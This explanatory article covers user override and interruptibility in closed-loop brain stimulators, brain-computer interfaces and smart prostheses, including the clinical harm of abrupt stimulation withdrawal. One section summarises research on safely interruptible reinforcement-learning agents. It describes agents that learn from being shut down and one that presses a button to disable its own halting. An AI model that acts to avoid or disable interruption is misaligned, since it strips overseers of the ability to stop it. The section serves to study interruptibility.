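# User override and interruptibility in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology

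## The devices and the people who control them

Closed-loop neurotechnology refers to devices that read signals from the nervous system and adjust their own output in response, without waiting for a person to decide. Some are implanted and send current into the brain to treat Parkinson's disease or epilepsy. Others use brain or muscle activity to move a cursor, a robotic arm or an artificial hand. User override is any act by which a person replaces, limits or stops what the device's algorithm would otherwise do. Depending on the device, that can mean pressing a button on a handset, holding a magnet over an implant, or making an appointment at a clinic.

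Nobody can approve every decision a closed-loop device makes. A brain stimulator, for example, may change its current many times a day while its owner is cooking or asleep. Instead, somebody sets limits beforehand, and somebody has a way to stop the automatic control if it goes wrong.

### Sensor, algorithm, actuator

In a closed loop, a sensor takes a measurement, a control algorithm works out a response, and an actuator carries it out. The response then changes what the sensor measures, which closes the loop. In a heated house, the thermometer is the sensor, the thermostat's comparison of the measured and chosen temperatures is the algorithm, and the boiler is the actuator. A heater on a timer is an open loop because it has no sensor, so it runs the same way in a warm week as in a cold one.

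Deep brain stimulation exists in both forms. A surgeon places electrodes deep in the brain and connects them to an implanted neurostimulator, which works much like a cardiac pacemaker. In continuous stimulation, the clinician chooses the settings and the device stimulates at those settings regardless of what the brain is doing. In adaptive deep brain stimulation (aDBS), the same electrodes also record local field potentials, the combined electrical rhythms of the nerve cells around them. An algorithm compares the strength of those rhythms with a threshold the clinician chose, and the neurostimulator raises or lowers its current accordingly.

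A closed-loop device responds to a measurement, which can misrepresent the condition it is meant to track. A thermostat in a sunny window, for example, leaves the rest of the house cold. NeuroPace (2013), the maker of an epilepsy implant, warned in its patient manual that the radio-frequency tag scanners in shops and libraries can produce signals that the implant detects as brain activity, triggering stimulation. Fixed stimulation cannot fail in this way because it does not depend on a reading. Much of the case for an override rests on such errors, in which the algorithm works as intended but the reading is wrong.

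A user's ability to intervene also depends on where the loop runs. *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes loops that stay within the skull from loops that pass through an external device such as a wheelchair or prosthesis. External loops may require the user to form an intention, whereas loops within the skull generally need no mental participation. Someone steering a cursor can at least try to steer it elsewhere, but someone with a brain stimulator needs a separate tool to intervene.

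### Four families of device

Adaptive deep brain stimulation is the newest approved form of brain stimulation. It senses brain rhythms between 8 and 30 cycles per second and adjusts only the amplitude of the current. Its users are people with Parkinson's disease whose medication no longer adequately controls their symptoms. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025), the agency approved the feature for Medtronic's Percept implants on 20 February 2025; Medtronic had sold it in Japan since May 2020 and in Europe since January 2025. Medtronic (2025) reported that more than 40,000 patients had Percept devices. Fewer use the adaptive mode, because Percept implants also treat other conditions and a clinician has to switch the mode on.

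A second manufacturer, the Milan company Newronika (2026), announced in July 2026 that the latest release of its adaptive system had received the CE mark, which permits sale in Europe. In the United States, the FDA cleared Newronika in February 2025 to begin a pivotal trial, the large study on which an application for approval rests (BioWorld, *Deep brain stimulation*). By mid-2026, *Adaptive deep brain stimulation in Parkinson disease* (Florin and Kühn, 2026) described the therapy as part of routine clinical practice.

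Responsive neurostimulation (RNS) treats epilepsy, and NeuroPace makes the only system on the market. The neurostimulator sits in the skull, with leads on or in the brain where seizures start. It monitors electrical activity continuously and delivers stimulation when it detects a pattern that the doctor considers a possible start of a seizure. Patients should not feel the stimulation. The system is for adults whose seizures begin in no more than two places in the brain and continue despite drugs. NeuroPace wants to extend it to generalized epilepsy, in which seizures arise across the whole brain, but as of its second-quarter 2026 report, it was still discussing that application with the FDA.

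A brain–computer interface (BCI) turns brain activity into commands. Its sensor may be an implant or a cap of electrodes on the scalp. Its decoder is software that translates the signals into an intended movement or word, which then drives a cursor, a speech program or a robotic arm. Medtronic's publicity also calls aDBS a BCI, though the term usually means a system the user commands. In an AI-assisted BCI, another algorithm helps complete what the user seems to be attempting. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes one that paired a scalp cap with a camera-based AI system. Four people tried it, including a man paralysed from the waist down. With the AI's help, he moved four blocks with a robotic arm in about six and a half minutes, a task he could not finish without it.

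Nearly all BCIs remain experimental. The exception is an implant from Neuracle, which China's medical products regulator approved in March 2026. It lets people with spinal cord injuries in the neck grasp objects with an air-driven glove. Yicai's *Chinese Startup Neuracle’s BCI System Is First in World to Be Cleared* says it is approved for people aged 18 to 60, and Fudan University, whose hospital helped lead the trial, says the clinical evidence comes from 32 cases. In the United States, Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reported in November 2026 that Neuralink had FDA permission for a pivotal trial, which is not approval of the implant, after work with more than 30 participants. In October 2026, Paradromics, whose implant translates intended speech, was still recruiting for an early feasibility study, the stage before a pivotal trial.

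*Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) found that the groups of participants were small, sometimes overlapping, and incompletely followed over the long term, which limits judgments about safety just as the implants begin to move into homes. The boundary between implants that deliver therapy and implants that let a person control a computer is also starting to blur. In *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (Alexander), the head of the German company Cortec describes a stroke patient whose single implant did both. For such a person, "switch it off" could mean stopping the therapeutic stimulation or stopping the computer control, with different consequences.

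Smart prostheses are artificial limbs with built-in sensors and a processor. A myoelectric hand uses electrical activity from the remaining arm muscles to control its motors, and some models also tighten their grip automatically when an object starts to slip. A microprocessor knee measures angle and load and adjusts its resistance during each step. Their users have lost a limb, and a prosthetist fits and adjusts the device. Both types have been sold commercially for decades. Limbs controlled by a brain implant belong with the experimental BCIs.

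### How much the algorithm decides

In approved brain stimulators, "adaptive" means that the device adjusts stimulation by fixed rules, without learning. With Medtronic's aDBS, the clinician selects the frequency band, one or more thresholds, the lowest and highest permitted current, and how fast the current may move between them. A clinician who knows these settings and the measured signal can work out what the stimulator will do. RNS also follows programmed rules. The doctor sets what counts as suspicious activity and what stimulation should follow, then revises both after reviewing stored recordings.

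A trained model gets its rule from examples. Developers give the software many labeled recordings, from which it learns the features that distinguish the labels, and they freeze the model before anyone relies on it. BCI decoders are usually trained this way, on recordings made while the user attempts known movements, so Neuracle's approved system probably is too. Some myoelectric hands on sale also use trained models, which learn to tell apart practice contractions recorded by the wearer. The clinician can't read a trained model's rule off a settings screen, but can still test the model and count its errors.

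For the brain stimulators, the machine learning that regulators have approved operates outside the loop. NeuroPace (2026) announced on 29 May 2026 that the FDA had approved ECoG Assistant, its first AI feature. The software flags brain recordings sent in by RNS patients that are likely to contain a seizure. NeuroPace's *AI ECoG Assistant* states that developers built the software on more than 124,000 expert-labelled recordings, and that it finds 93% of the recordings in which three epilepsy specialists had identified seizures. The company does not give a false-alarm rate there. A conference abstract, *SeizureID™*, reports 96% accuracy for what appears to be a forerunner, using data from 100 patients. That figure covers only channels where all three experts agreed, which presumably leaves out the hardest cases.

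ECoG Assistant does not trigger stimulation, but it can influence it, because a doctor who sees a different selection of recordings may choose different settings. The safeguard is that the doctor, not the model, chooses the settings, and its value depends on the doctor's willingness to look beyond the flagged recordings. Medtronic's Electrode Identifier, which the FDA approved alongside aDBS, is also used during programming, to help clinicians choose electrode contacts. Medtronic's announcement does not describe it as machine learning.

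A controller that keeps learning in use would change its own rule after the clinician had checked it. Neither Medtronic's aDBS nor RNS does this. Tesink and colleagues treat adaptive machine learning as a likely future for closed-loop devices, and most ethical concerns about AI-driven implants are about that future. The closest system in recent research only monitors the brain. Newsroom America's *Patients Talk Back to Epilepsy Monitors in Real Time, Cutting False Alarms* (2026) describes this University of Pennsylvania system, which let 13 hospital patients use a smartphone to ask about their own brain recordings. When the system detected a possible seizure, it prompted the patients for information. They responded more than 67% of the time, and the system learned from their replies. False alarms fell by about 80%.

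That result shows patients correcting an algorithm, which is itself a kind of override, but it does not show whether the same method would be safe in a stimulator. A mistaken correction to a monitor causes a missed or needless alert, while in a stimulator it would change the treatment. Patients may also report some seizures inaccurately, because seizures can take away awareness. Clinician-set limits on current would still restrict a learning controller, whatever it had learned, but they would not ensure that it worked well within those limits.

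### Who holds which control

Five groups of people can have some hold on these devices, through quite different tools.

| Person | Tool | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Patient or user | Patient programmer (aDBS), magnet (RNS), own brain or muscle signals (BCI, prosthesis) | Pausing or stopping, adjustment within set limits, steering |
| Carer | The patient's handset or magnet | The same functions, when the patient cannot use them |
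| Clinician | Clinician programmer | Thresholds, limits, choice of adaptive or continuous mode |
| Researcher | Experimental software and the trial protocol | The decoder, the amount of AI assistance, the end of a session |
| Manufacturer | Firmware and software releases | Which functions exist at all |

Patients have less control than the handset might suggest. In Tomorrow Edition's *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (2026), a blogger with Parkinson's disease describes weeks when his adaptive system kept dropping to the lowest current his clinic had allowed, which suited sleep but was too weak for the day. He could make small adjustments under continuous stimulation but not in adaptive mode, so every correction needed the clinic. He eventually returned to continuous stimulation. This is one person's experience, but it shows that a patient who can leave automatic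 control may still be unable to correct it.

Accounts of the technology rarely mention carers, yet the approvals depend on them. The FDA's summary rules out Medtronic's system for patients who cannot operate the control device and have no one to help them, and NeuroPace's manual sets the same condition for its magnet and remote monitor. Patients use the monitor to collect recordings and send them to a database, but cannot control the implant with it. Under the 2013 manual, only the doctor could open the database.

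Manufacturers have the least visible control, but in one respect the most far-reaching, because they can change what an implant is able to do after the operation, and so what its owner may need to override. Medtronic built the adaptive feature into its Percept implants from the start but left it disabled. The FDA approved the first Percept model in June 2020, so some American patients carried the dormant function for more than four years before new clinician software could turn it on without further surgery. A clinician still has to choose it for each patient.

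When control is divided in this way, three questions matter most to the person who lives with the device: who can stop it and what it does once stopped, what regulators require its makers to provide, and what patients experience when an algorithm acts on their brain or moves a limb for them. The third question includes whether patients keep a sense of agency, the feeling that they are causing an action themselves.

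## What it means to interrupt a closed-loop device

Switching off a closed-loop device can mean several different things. A person with a brain stimulator may want the current to stop, or may only want the algorithm to stop changing it. Someone whose robotic arm is reaching for the wrong cup wants to cancel that reach and keep using the arm. These acts differ in who triggers the override, what it affects, how fast it works, and what state the device enters afterward.

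### Four questions about any override

A patient, carer, clinician or researcher can interrupt a closed-loop device. The interruption can affect as little as one grasp or as much as the device's whole output. It can also change the mode (automatic or fixed) or the settings within which the algorithm works. If the controller learns, they can pause the learning too. If they pause only the output, the controller could go on recording brain signals and revising its rule in the background, and the patient would then resume a different controller from the one they paused.

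Whether an override is fast enough depends on how quickly the loop it interrupts changes the stimulation. According to the FDA, clinicians can set Medtronic's aDBS to ramp the current up or down over anything from a quarter of a second to 30 minutes. A patient who feels the treatment going wrong during a 30-minute ramp has time to find the handset, but a quarter-second ramp finishes before anyone could react, so a pause can undo the change but not prevent it.

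A handset may offer two kinds of stop side by side, which makes it easy to overlook the state that follows each one. *Taming Parkinson's Disease with Intelligent Brain Pacemakers* (University of California, San Francisco, 2024) describes a research version of aDBS whose users could either leave the adaptive mode or turn the treatment off. In Medtronic's system, pausing returns the patient to a fixed level of stimulation that the clinician has programmed, while switching off stops stimulation.

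| Act | Usual trigger | What it affects | How fast it works | State afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoing one action | User | One movement, word or command | Must arrive before the action is complete, or while it is still reversible | Automatic control continues with the next action |
| Adjusting within limits | Patient | Settings | Usually seconds to minutes | Automatic control continues with new settings |
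| Pausing | Patient or carer | Mode | Usually seconds | Algorithm suspended; the device may keep working at fixed settings |
| Switching off | Patient, carer or clinician | All output | Usually seconds | No stimulation or powered movement until someone restarts it |
| Ending therapy | Patient and clinician together | The treatment as a whole | Often weeks, sometimes with surgery | Implant inactive or removed |

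Few devices offer every type of interruption in the table. The blogger with the adaptive stimulator, for instance, could not adjust it in adaptive mode. Ending therapy, unlike the other types, is hard to reverse, and some trial participants have had to give up implants they wanted to keep.

### Pauses and fallbacks

A fallback mode is not an override in this sense, because no person triggers it. The device stops automatic control when it detects a fault, such as a broken lead or a missing signal. A fallback may leave the patient in the same state as a pause, such as stimulation at a fixed level, but different kinds of problems can trigger the two.

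Fault detection can catch problems that nobody feels, and it works while the patient is asleep. But it only catches faults that an engineer anticipated, and the easiest to detect are missing or physically impossible readings. Interference from the shop scanners that can set off an epilepsy implant is harder to detect because it produces readings that resemble brain activity. A patient can respond to things the device has no sensor for, such as slurred speech, tingling, or a mood that feels wrong.

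People miss problems too. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), which is non-binding guidance, lists automation bias, the tendency of users to believe automated information without checking it, among the hazards of automation. A patient who trusts the algorithm may blame a bad afternoon on the disease and not press pause. A device with both a pause and a fallback is therefore better protected than a device with only one, provided that both lead to a state the patient can tolerate.

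An empty battery can stop a stimulator without anyone deciding to stop it and without any fallback mode. Most of what doctors know about suddenly losing deep brain stimulation comes from empty batteries and from infections that forced surgeons to remove the hardware. The cases below involve continuous stimulation, but they are still relevant to adaptive devices because switching off either kind removes the current.

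### When losing stimulation does harm

Abruptly stopping deep brain stimulation always worsens movement in people with Parkinson's disease, according to *Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson’s Disease Patients* (Ömercikoğlu Özden, Durmaz Çelik and colleagues, 2026). A few patients develop a far more dangerous condition, deep brain stimulation withdrawal syndrome. They become so stiff that they can barely move or swallow, and they may also run a fever, become confused and lose stable control of functions such as blood pressure. The syndrome begins within hours to days, and raising the dose of Parkinson's drugs often fails to relieve it.

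Ömercikoğlu Özden and colleagues reviewed the records of 210 patients treated in Turkey. The battery had run down in 28 patients, most of whom had only a temporary worsening of movement. Three needed intensive care, or 1.4% of the whole group and about one in nine of those whose battery failed. Age, disease duration and drug dose before surgery did not distinguish the 28 from the other patients. Because there were only three severe cases, the researchers did not test statistically for what had made those patients vulnerable.

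The outcomes were worse in a series that the German Society of Neurology cites in its guideline, *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes*. At one center with 434 patients, 15 lost part of their system to infection and went two to three months without stimulation. Twelve waited at home with severe movement problems. The other three developed the syndrome and needed intensive care, and two died. Three out of 15 is a higher rate than three out of 28, but both groups are small and their situations differ. A surgeon can replace an empty battery quickly, but after an infection the standard advice is to wait at least six weeks before implanting anything new.

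That wait may be part of the danger. The guideline also describes five patients with the syndrome who received a new stimulator early, after an average of 23 days, on the other side of the chest and under antibiotics. All five survived and could manage daily life independently a year later. *Parkinsonism-Hyperpyrexia Syndrome* (Azar, Jaber and colleagues, 2022) tabulates published cases, including one man who died after receiving his replacement late and two who died without ever receiving one. Those two appear to be the men who died in the German series, so the papers should not be counted as separate evidence.

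Doctors can also fail to recognize that a stimulator has stopped working. Azar and colleagues describe a 76-year-old woman who arrived at hospital feverish, rigid and unresponsive to pain. The team treated her for infection for nearly a week, then suspected a Parkinson's crisis and raised her drug dose, which didn't help. They then discovered that nobody had ever replaced her stimulator's battery. She received a new one on her ninth day in hospital and improved within hours.

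This evidence does not establish a one-in-nine risk of intensive care from pressing "off" for a few minutes, because Ömercikoğlu Özden and colleagues excluded patients whose stimulation had been stopped on purpose for programming or experiments. They also point out that case reports overrepresent disasters. Still, Azar and colleagues' table includes a 74-year-old man whose stimulator was switched off rather than out of battery. He recovered after doctors switched it on again and replaced the implant.

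The German guideline lists features that seem to raise the risk of switching off stimulation, though it rates the evidence as weak. They include more than five years with electrodes on both sides of the brain, more than 15 years of disease, older age, and a response to stimulation so good that the patient takes little medication. If these features do raise the risk, switching off becomes more dangerous as the years pass, and most dangerous for the people whom the treatment has helped most. A clinic that explains the off switch only once, just after surgery, would then be explaining it when the risk is lowest.

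### Relapse when psychiatric stimulation stops

Deep brain stimulation for psychiatric illness is mostly experimental, though since 2009 US doctors have been able to use it for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) under a special exemption. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Major Depression and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (Kilian, Bewernick and colleagues, 2020) reviews what happens when stimulation stops. In reports on 16 people with OCD who lost stimulation by accident, 13 got worse. One became acutely suicidal, with symptoms more severe than before surgery.

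Evidence from planned interruptions is similar. In *Rebound of affective symptoms following acute cessation of deep brain stimulation* (2014), Ooms, Blankers and colleagues switched off stimulation for one week in 16 people with OCD who had been treated for at least a year. Scores for OCD symptoms rose by 50%, for anxiety by 80% and for depression by 83%. Anxiety and depression rose to about 40% above their levels before surgery, which suggests a rebound on top of the returning illness. Ooms and colleagues report this increase for the group, but a review by Kilian and colleagues attributes it to two of the patients, so it is uncertain how common the rebound was.

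Everyone in that study knew the stimulator was off, and dread alone can make people feel worse. Blinded trials mostly avoid this problem. In the largest that Kilian and colleagues found, 16 people with depression spent one period with stimulation on and one with it off, without knowing which was which. Their average score on the Hamilton depression scale, where higher is worse, was 13.6 with stimulation and 23.1 without. The researchers had to end the off period early to prevent full relapses. Two other depression trials dropped their off phase after three patients in each deteriorated. In a small anorexia trial, *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Nucleus Accumbens in Severe Enduring Anorexia Nervosa*, both patients who had responded fully worsened during a blinded month off and recovered once stimulation resumed.

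The speed of relapse varies widely. A man with OCD forgot his recharger on a four-day trip, and his symptoms, including suicidality, returned in full over about 24 hours, according to *Integrating precision medicine in the study and clinical treatment*. Other people took four to six weeks to decline, and some did not decline at all. *Sustained Recovery in a Treatment-Refractory Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder Patient* describes a man who was almost free of symptoms when his psychiatrist found, during a routine check, that the battery had run out long before, though nobody could tell when. He may have needed stimulation only temporarily, or his recovery may have had other causes.

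Patients do not always recover as soon as stimulation restarts. *Long-term deep brain stimulation of the ventral anterior limb*, a follow-up of people treated for depression, reports that one patient who had responded well needed hospital care when the battery ran out. Surgeons replaced it a few weeks later, and full recovery took several more months. Patients had regained their response quickly after the study's earlier planned off phase. The paper suggests that the long gap may explain the difference, but the evidence is a single case.

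Kilian and colleagues' own patient shows how a device's default state can prolong harm. He was a German police officer whose depression had been much better for seven years. In September 2019 he called the clinic with severe symptoms and suicidal thoughts, but felt unable to travel there. In November he happened to check his device and found the stimulation off. The battery had run flat, recharging it had not restarted the stimulation, and no alert had told him. He switched the stimulation back on himself, but he needed new settings in January and did not fully recover until May 2020. A stimulator that restarted after charging, or a handset that displayed a warning, could have shortened his relapse considerably.

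### A knee and a cup

The safest way to stop a device that moves can change within a second. If the motor in a powered artificial knee shuts down mid-step and the joint goes slack while the wearer's weight is on that leg, the knee buckles. If the joint instead locks straight while the leg is swinging forward, the toe may catch the ground. An engineer has to either choose a single stop state and accept one of these risks, or keep enough sensing and power in reserve to tell which half of the step the wearer is in.

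Suppose someone with paralysis is using a robotic arm to drink hot tea and asks it to stop while the cup is tilted near their face. Opening the hand would spill the tea. Cutting power might let the arm sag. Freezing in place is better than either, but it leaves a hot drink over a person who cannot move away. The user probably wants the arm to level the cup, back away and set it down, but that requires several more seconds of the automatic movement they asked to stop.

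A stop command sometimes has to let the device finish a movement safely, and someone must decide in advance which movements count as finishing. The user also needs a second command that halts everything immediately, in case the safe finish itself goes wrong. With a brain stimulator, the nearest equivalent to a safe finish is to keep stimulating at a fixed level or to lower the current gradually.

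### Controllers that learn from being stopped

A system is interruptible if anyone authorized can stop it at any time, without the stop causing harm and without the system resisting. Devices that follow fixed rules meet the last condition automatically, but a controller that learns from experience may not, because it could also learn from being stopped.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. Over time it shifts toward the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), use the example of a warehouse robot to show how interruptions can distort this process. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, because carrying matters more. But it rains half the time, and whenever it rains a person shuts the robot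 down and brings it inside, so it earns nothing. An attempt to carry a box is now worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors and sort. The person meant only to protect the robot from the rain, but the robot learned from the shutdowns as if they were part of its task.

An agent with more options might learn to prevent the stop. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes one where the shortest route to a goal crosses a square on which the agent has a 50% chance of being halted. A longer route passes over a button that disables the halting. An agent that simply maximizes its reward takes the longer route and presses the button, even without any fear of being switched off, because being halted would reduce its reward.

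Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behavior, not as an event in its surroundings. While interrupted, the agent follows a separate "interruption policy", such as standing still, and afterward it returns to its own policy. A stimulator that drops to a fixed current when the user presses pause fits this description. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its learned behavior still approaches what would be best if it were never interrupted again.

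Whether an agent meets that standard depends on a detail of how it learns. Both of the classic methods they examine, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation. After every step they nudge the estimate toward a target, which is the reward just received plus a discounted value for what comes next:

- Q-learning's target: reward + γ × (value of the best action available next)
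- Sarsa's target: reward + γ × (value of the action actually taken next)

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. If a person interrupts and forces the next action, Q-learning still updates using the best action that was available. Sarsa uses the forced action, so any reward lost to the interruption lowers its estimate of the action before it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not. They repair Sarsa by updating its table with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. They left open whether the same could be done for methods that adjust a policy directly without such a table. *AI Safety Gridworlds* groups one family of these methods, policy gradient, with Sarsa as not safely interruptible in its standard form but sometimes fixable with a simple change.

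One condition of the proof is that pressing the stop button must occasionally have no effect, because a Q-learning agent can learn what would have happened without interruptions only if some presses fail. These failures become rarer with time. Under one schedule in the paper, with its constant set to the maximum, one press in ten would still fail after the agent had been in the same situation 100 times, and one in a hundred after 10,000 times. A smaller constant makes failures rarer but also slows learning. No clinician would accept a pause button that fails at random, so a medical device would have to do without the guarantee or get the missing experience elsewhere, for instance in simulation.

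### A stimulator paused for slurred speech

Strong stimulation for Parkinson's disease can slur speech. A hypothetical learning stimulator chooses its current once a minute, and its reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is how much it suppresses the brain rhythm linked to stiffness. Strong current earns 1 but slurs the user's speech, while gentle current earns 0.9 and leaves it clear. Whenever her speech slurs, the user presses pause, and for the next minute the stimulator runs at a weak fixed setting that earns 0.4. The discount factor γ is 0.5, so each minute counts half as much as the one before it.

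Q-learning values strong current as though no pause would follow. Strong current forever is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or 2. A minute of gentle current followed by strong current forever is worth 0.9 + 1, or 1.9, so the stimulator settles on strong current. Sarsa counts the paused minute. Gentle current forever is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 and so on, or 1.8. A minute of strong current, then a paused minute, then gentle current forever is worth 1 + 0.2 + 0.45, or 1.65, so with Sarsa the stimulator settles on gentle current.

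By Orseau and Armstrong's definition, Q-learning has behaved correctly and Sarsa has been biased by the interruptions. The user would disagree, because Sarsa gives her the treatment she wanted. Q-learning never learns from her pauses, so she has to pause the device again every time it returns to strong current, for as long as she owns it.

The conflict arises because the theory assumes, as Orseau and Armstrong explicitly state, that the designers have chosen the right reward. This is reasonable for the robot in the rain, whose task really was to carry boxes. The stimulator's reward is incomplete because it counts a brain rhythm but not speech. Each pause is evidence of that omission, and an algorithm built to ignore pauses discards the evidence.

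This doesn't mean that stimulators should use Sarsa, because the algorithm has no access to the reason for a pause. If the user also paused the device before concerts because its changes distracted her, Sarsa would count those pauses against whatever current was running at the time. The algorithm also learns to avoid pauses rather than slurred speech, and settings that left her too slow or too apathetic to pick up the handset would reduce pauses just as well. This worry is theoretical, but a brain stimulator, unlike the warehouse robot, acts on the organ its user needs to decide to stop it.

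In a better design, the pause button would stop the algorithm without also training it. The handset would then prompt the patient for her reason, much as the Pennsylvania epilepsy monitor prompted patients about possible seizures, and send her answer to the clinician. Suppose the clinician then changes the reward to subtract 0.2 for each minute of slurred speech. Strong current would now earn 0.8 and gentle current 0.9, so Q-learning would pick gentle current without any pauses. Lowering the maximum current would have much the same effect without changing the reward. Both remedies depend on the patient knowing why she pressed the button and on someone at the clinic reading her answer.

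Orseau and Armstrong also mention interruptions that the agent knows about in advance, such as a shutdown at two o'clock every night. In this case the agent should plan for the stop and leave its work in good order beforehand, but their method makes it ignore interruptions. They suggest that known interruptions may need a completely different solution. A stimulator due to be off for a medical procedure raises the same problem.

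### How far learning stimulators have got

Stimulators that learn are still used only in research, and even experimental systems that adapt very quickly may not learn by reinforcement. In UCSF's *Brain Stimulation That Adapts to Parkinson’s Patients’ Every Step* (2026), researchers identified the brain signals that accompanied walking in each of five people with Parkinson's disease, then programmed the stimulator to respond to those signals in real time, so the device followed a rule the researchers had worked out.

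Reinforcement learning has reached patients in a restricted form. Gao and Feng (2023), in *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, trained a controller on existing clinical data so it could learn without experimenting on patients. They also developed a way to estimate a controller's performance from past data, because clinical protocols require evidence of safety before a patient tries one. In clinical experiments, their controller worked as well as continuous stimulation and used significantly less energy. If engineers freeze such a controller before use, a patient's pauses cannot change it. But pauses in the training data could still have shaped it, so the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa can still matter.

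Most controllers designed to learn inside the implant are still computer models. Ravivarapu, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Controller for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson’s Disease*, name three obstacles: existing methods need too much data, their trial and error is unstable, and implants have little computing power. Despite its title, *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation* (2025) trained its algorithm on a brain-on-chip model of the regions involved in Parkinson's disease, not in a living animal. It restricted the algorithm to signals that doctors could also record from living tissue.

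In *Bandit Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation*, Gupta, Carter and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler learning algorithm, called a bandit, which chooses among combinations of stimulation frequency and amplitude and tracks which has worked best. It needs no prior training, and its choices are transparent enough for a clinician to guide. In a computer model of the relevant brain circuits, it suppressed the abnormal rhythm better than more elaborate neural-network methods and used less power. For overriding a device, the transparency may matter more than the better performance, because a clinician can see which settings the algorithm favors and rule some out.

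Algorithms have learned during stimulation in people, but with devices outside the skull. *A first realization of reinforcement learning-based closed-loop EEG-TMS* (Humaidan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 25 healthy volunteers. A cap of electrodes recorded a rhythm over the brain's movement areas while two magnetic coils delivered pulses through the scalp. Before each pulse, the algorithm chose one of eight points in the rhythm's cycle. The reward depended on the size of the twitch that the pulse produced in a hand muscle. In one condition, it was the current average twitch size minus 1.5 times the size at the start, so larger twitches earned more. In another condition, smaller twitches earned more. The pulses came every two to three seconds, so the 400 learning trials took roughly a quarter of an hour.

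The algorithm came to favor particular points in the cycle. After it was trained to enlarge the twitches, pulses at its chosen point produced larger twitches than at the start, while pulses at random points did not. After it was trained to shrink them, they were not significantly smaller than at the start, and half an hour later they were larger. Results varied widely between sessions with the same person. A learning implant would operate with that variability every day, with no experimenter present to stop the device.

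The algorithm in that study was deep Q-learning, a variant of Q-learning, which Orseau and Armstrong found safely interruptible. Their proof covers a version that stores every value in a table and visits every situation repeatedly. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that estimates values for situations it has not encountered, so the proof does not automatically apply. To show that a patient's pauses did not bias such a controller, an engineer would have to train one copy with pauses and another without, then compare what the two had learned.

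## Pausing the algorithm in adaptive deep brain stimulation

Medtronic's adaptive stimulation feature, BrainSense aDBS, does not learn, so it applies the same rule with the same settings when a user resumes it after a pause. How well the pause button protects a patient depends on choices a clinician made earlier, including the fixed level to which the current returns when the user pauses the algorithm.

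### From brain rhythm to current

The implant measures the strength of the brain's rhythms in one narrow frequency band. In Medtronic's pivotal trial, described in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024), clinicians chose the band by finding the strongest peak between 8 and 30 Hz (cycles per second) and taking a 5 Hz range around it. Activity in this range tends to be strong when a person with Parkinson's disease is stiff and slow, and weaker when medication or stimulation is working.

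The algorithm can respond to the reading in two modes. In single-threshold mode, the current rises toward its upper limit when the reading is above a set value and falls toward its lower limit when it is below. By default each change takes a quarter of a second, fast enough to respond to individual bursts of the rhythm. Dual-threshold mode uses two values and holds the current steady while the reading is between them. By default the current takes 2.5 minutes to ramp up and 5 minutes to ramp down, which suits the slower rise and fall of medication levels over a day.

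In both modes, the reading has to stay past a threshold for a set time, called the onset duration, before the current starts to change. This lets the device ignore brief glitches. According to the FDA, clinicians can set the onset duration to as much as 30 seconds in single-threshold mode and 6 minutes in dual-threshold mode. Stanslaski and colleagues describe much shorter settings of under about half a second in single-threshold mode and one to two seconds in dual-threshold mode.

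The clinician must also set an upper and a lower limit on the current. The software accepts any value from 0 to 25.5 milliamps (mA), about ten times the average current in the trial, so protection depends far more on the clinician's judgment than on the software. In the trial, clinicians set the upper limit with the patient off medication, at the highest constant current that was safe and controlled symptoms with few side effects. They set the lower limit at the lowest constant current that still controlled symptoms when the patient was on medication. Earlier studies had let the current fall to zero, and in at least one of them symptoms sometimes returned.

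These limits confine the algorithm to a narrow range of currents. *Programming Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in the Clinic* (Herrington, Beudel and colleagues, 2024) reports an average gap between the limits of 0.8 mA in single-threshold mode and 0.9 mA in dual-threshold mode, about a third of the average current. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Busch, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) followed eight patients in Berlin who tried the commercial version in dual-threshold mode. The six who stayed on it had an average gap of 0.58 mA.

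A few tenths of a milliamp can matter. One man in Berlin had tremor when his current reached its lower limit of 2.2 mA, especially just before a dose of medication, so his clinicians raised the limit to 2.4 mA. Thresholds can also be wrong. At the first follow-up visit, the current was stuck at one of its limits in 6 of the 16 brain hemispheres that Busch and colleagues treated. A stimulator in that state does not adapt the current, and its user may feel only that the treatment is too weak or too strong.

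### What the patient can change

The patient's handset has no control for the thresholds, the limits or the ramp times. Medtronic's *Percept™ PC Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) patient handbook* describes these functions:

| Control | Who has it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pause or resume adaptive therapy | Patients whose clinician has enabled adaptive therapy | Stimulation continues at fixed settings that the clinician chose |
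| Therapy off or on | Standard | Stimulation stops; switching on restores the previous settings |
| Change group | Patients whose clinician has set up alternatives | The implant switches to another preset program |
| Raise or lower stimulation | Patients whose clinician allows it | The current changes for the left or right side of the body; a "revert" button restores the clinician's setting |
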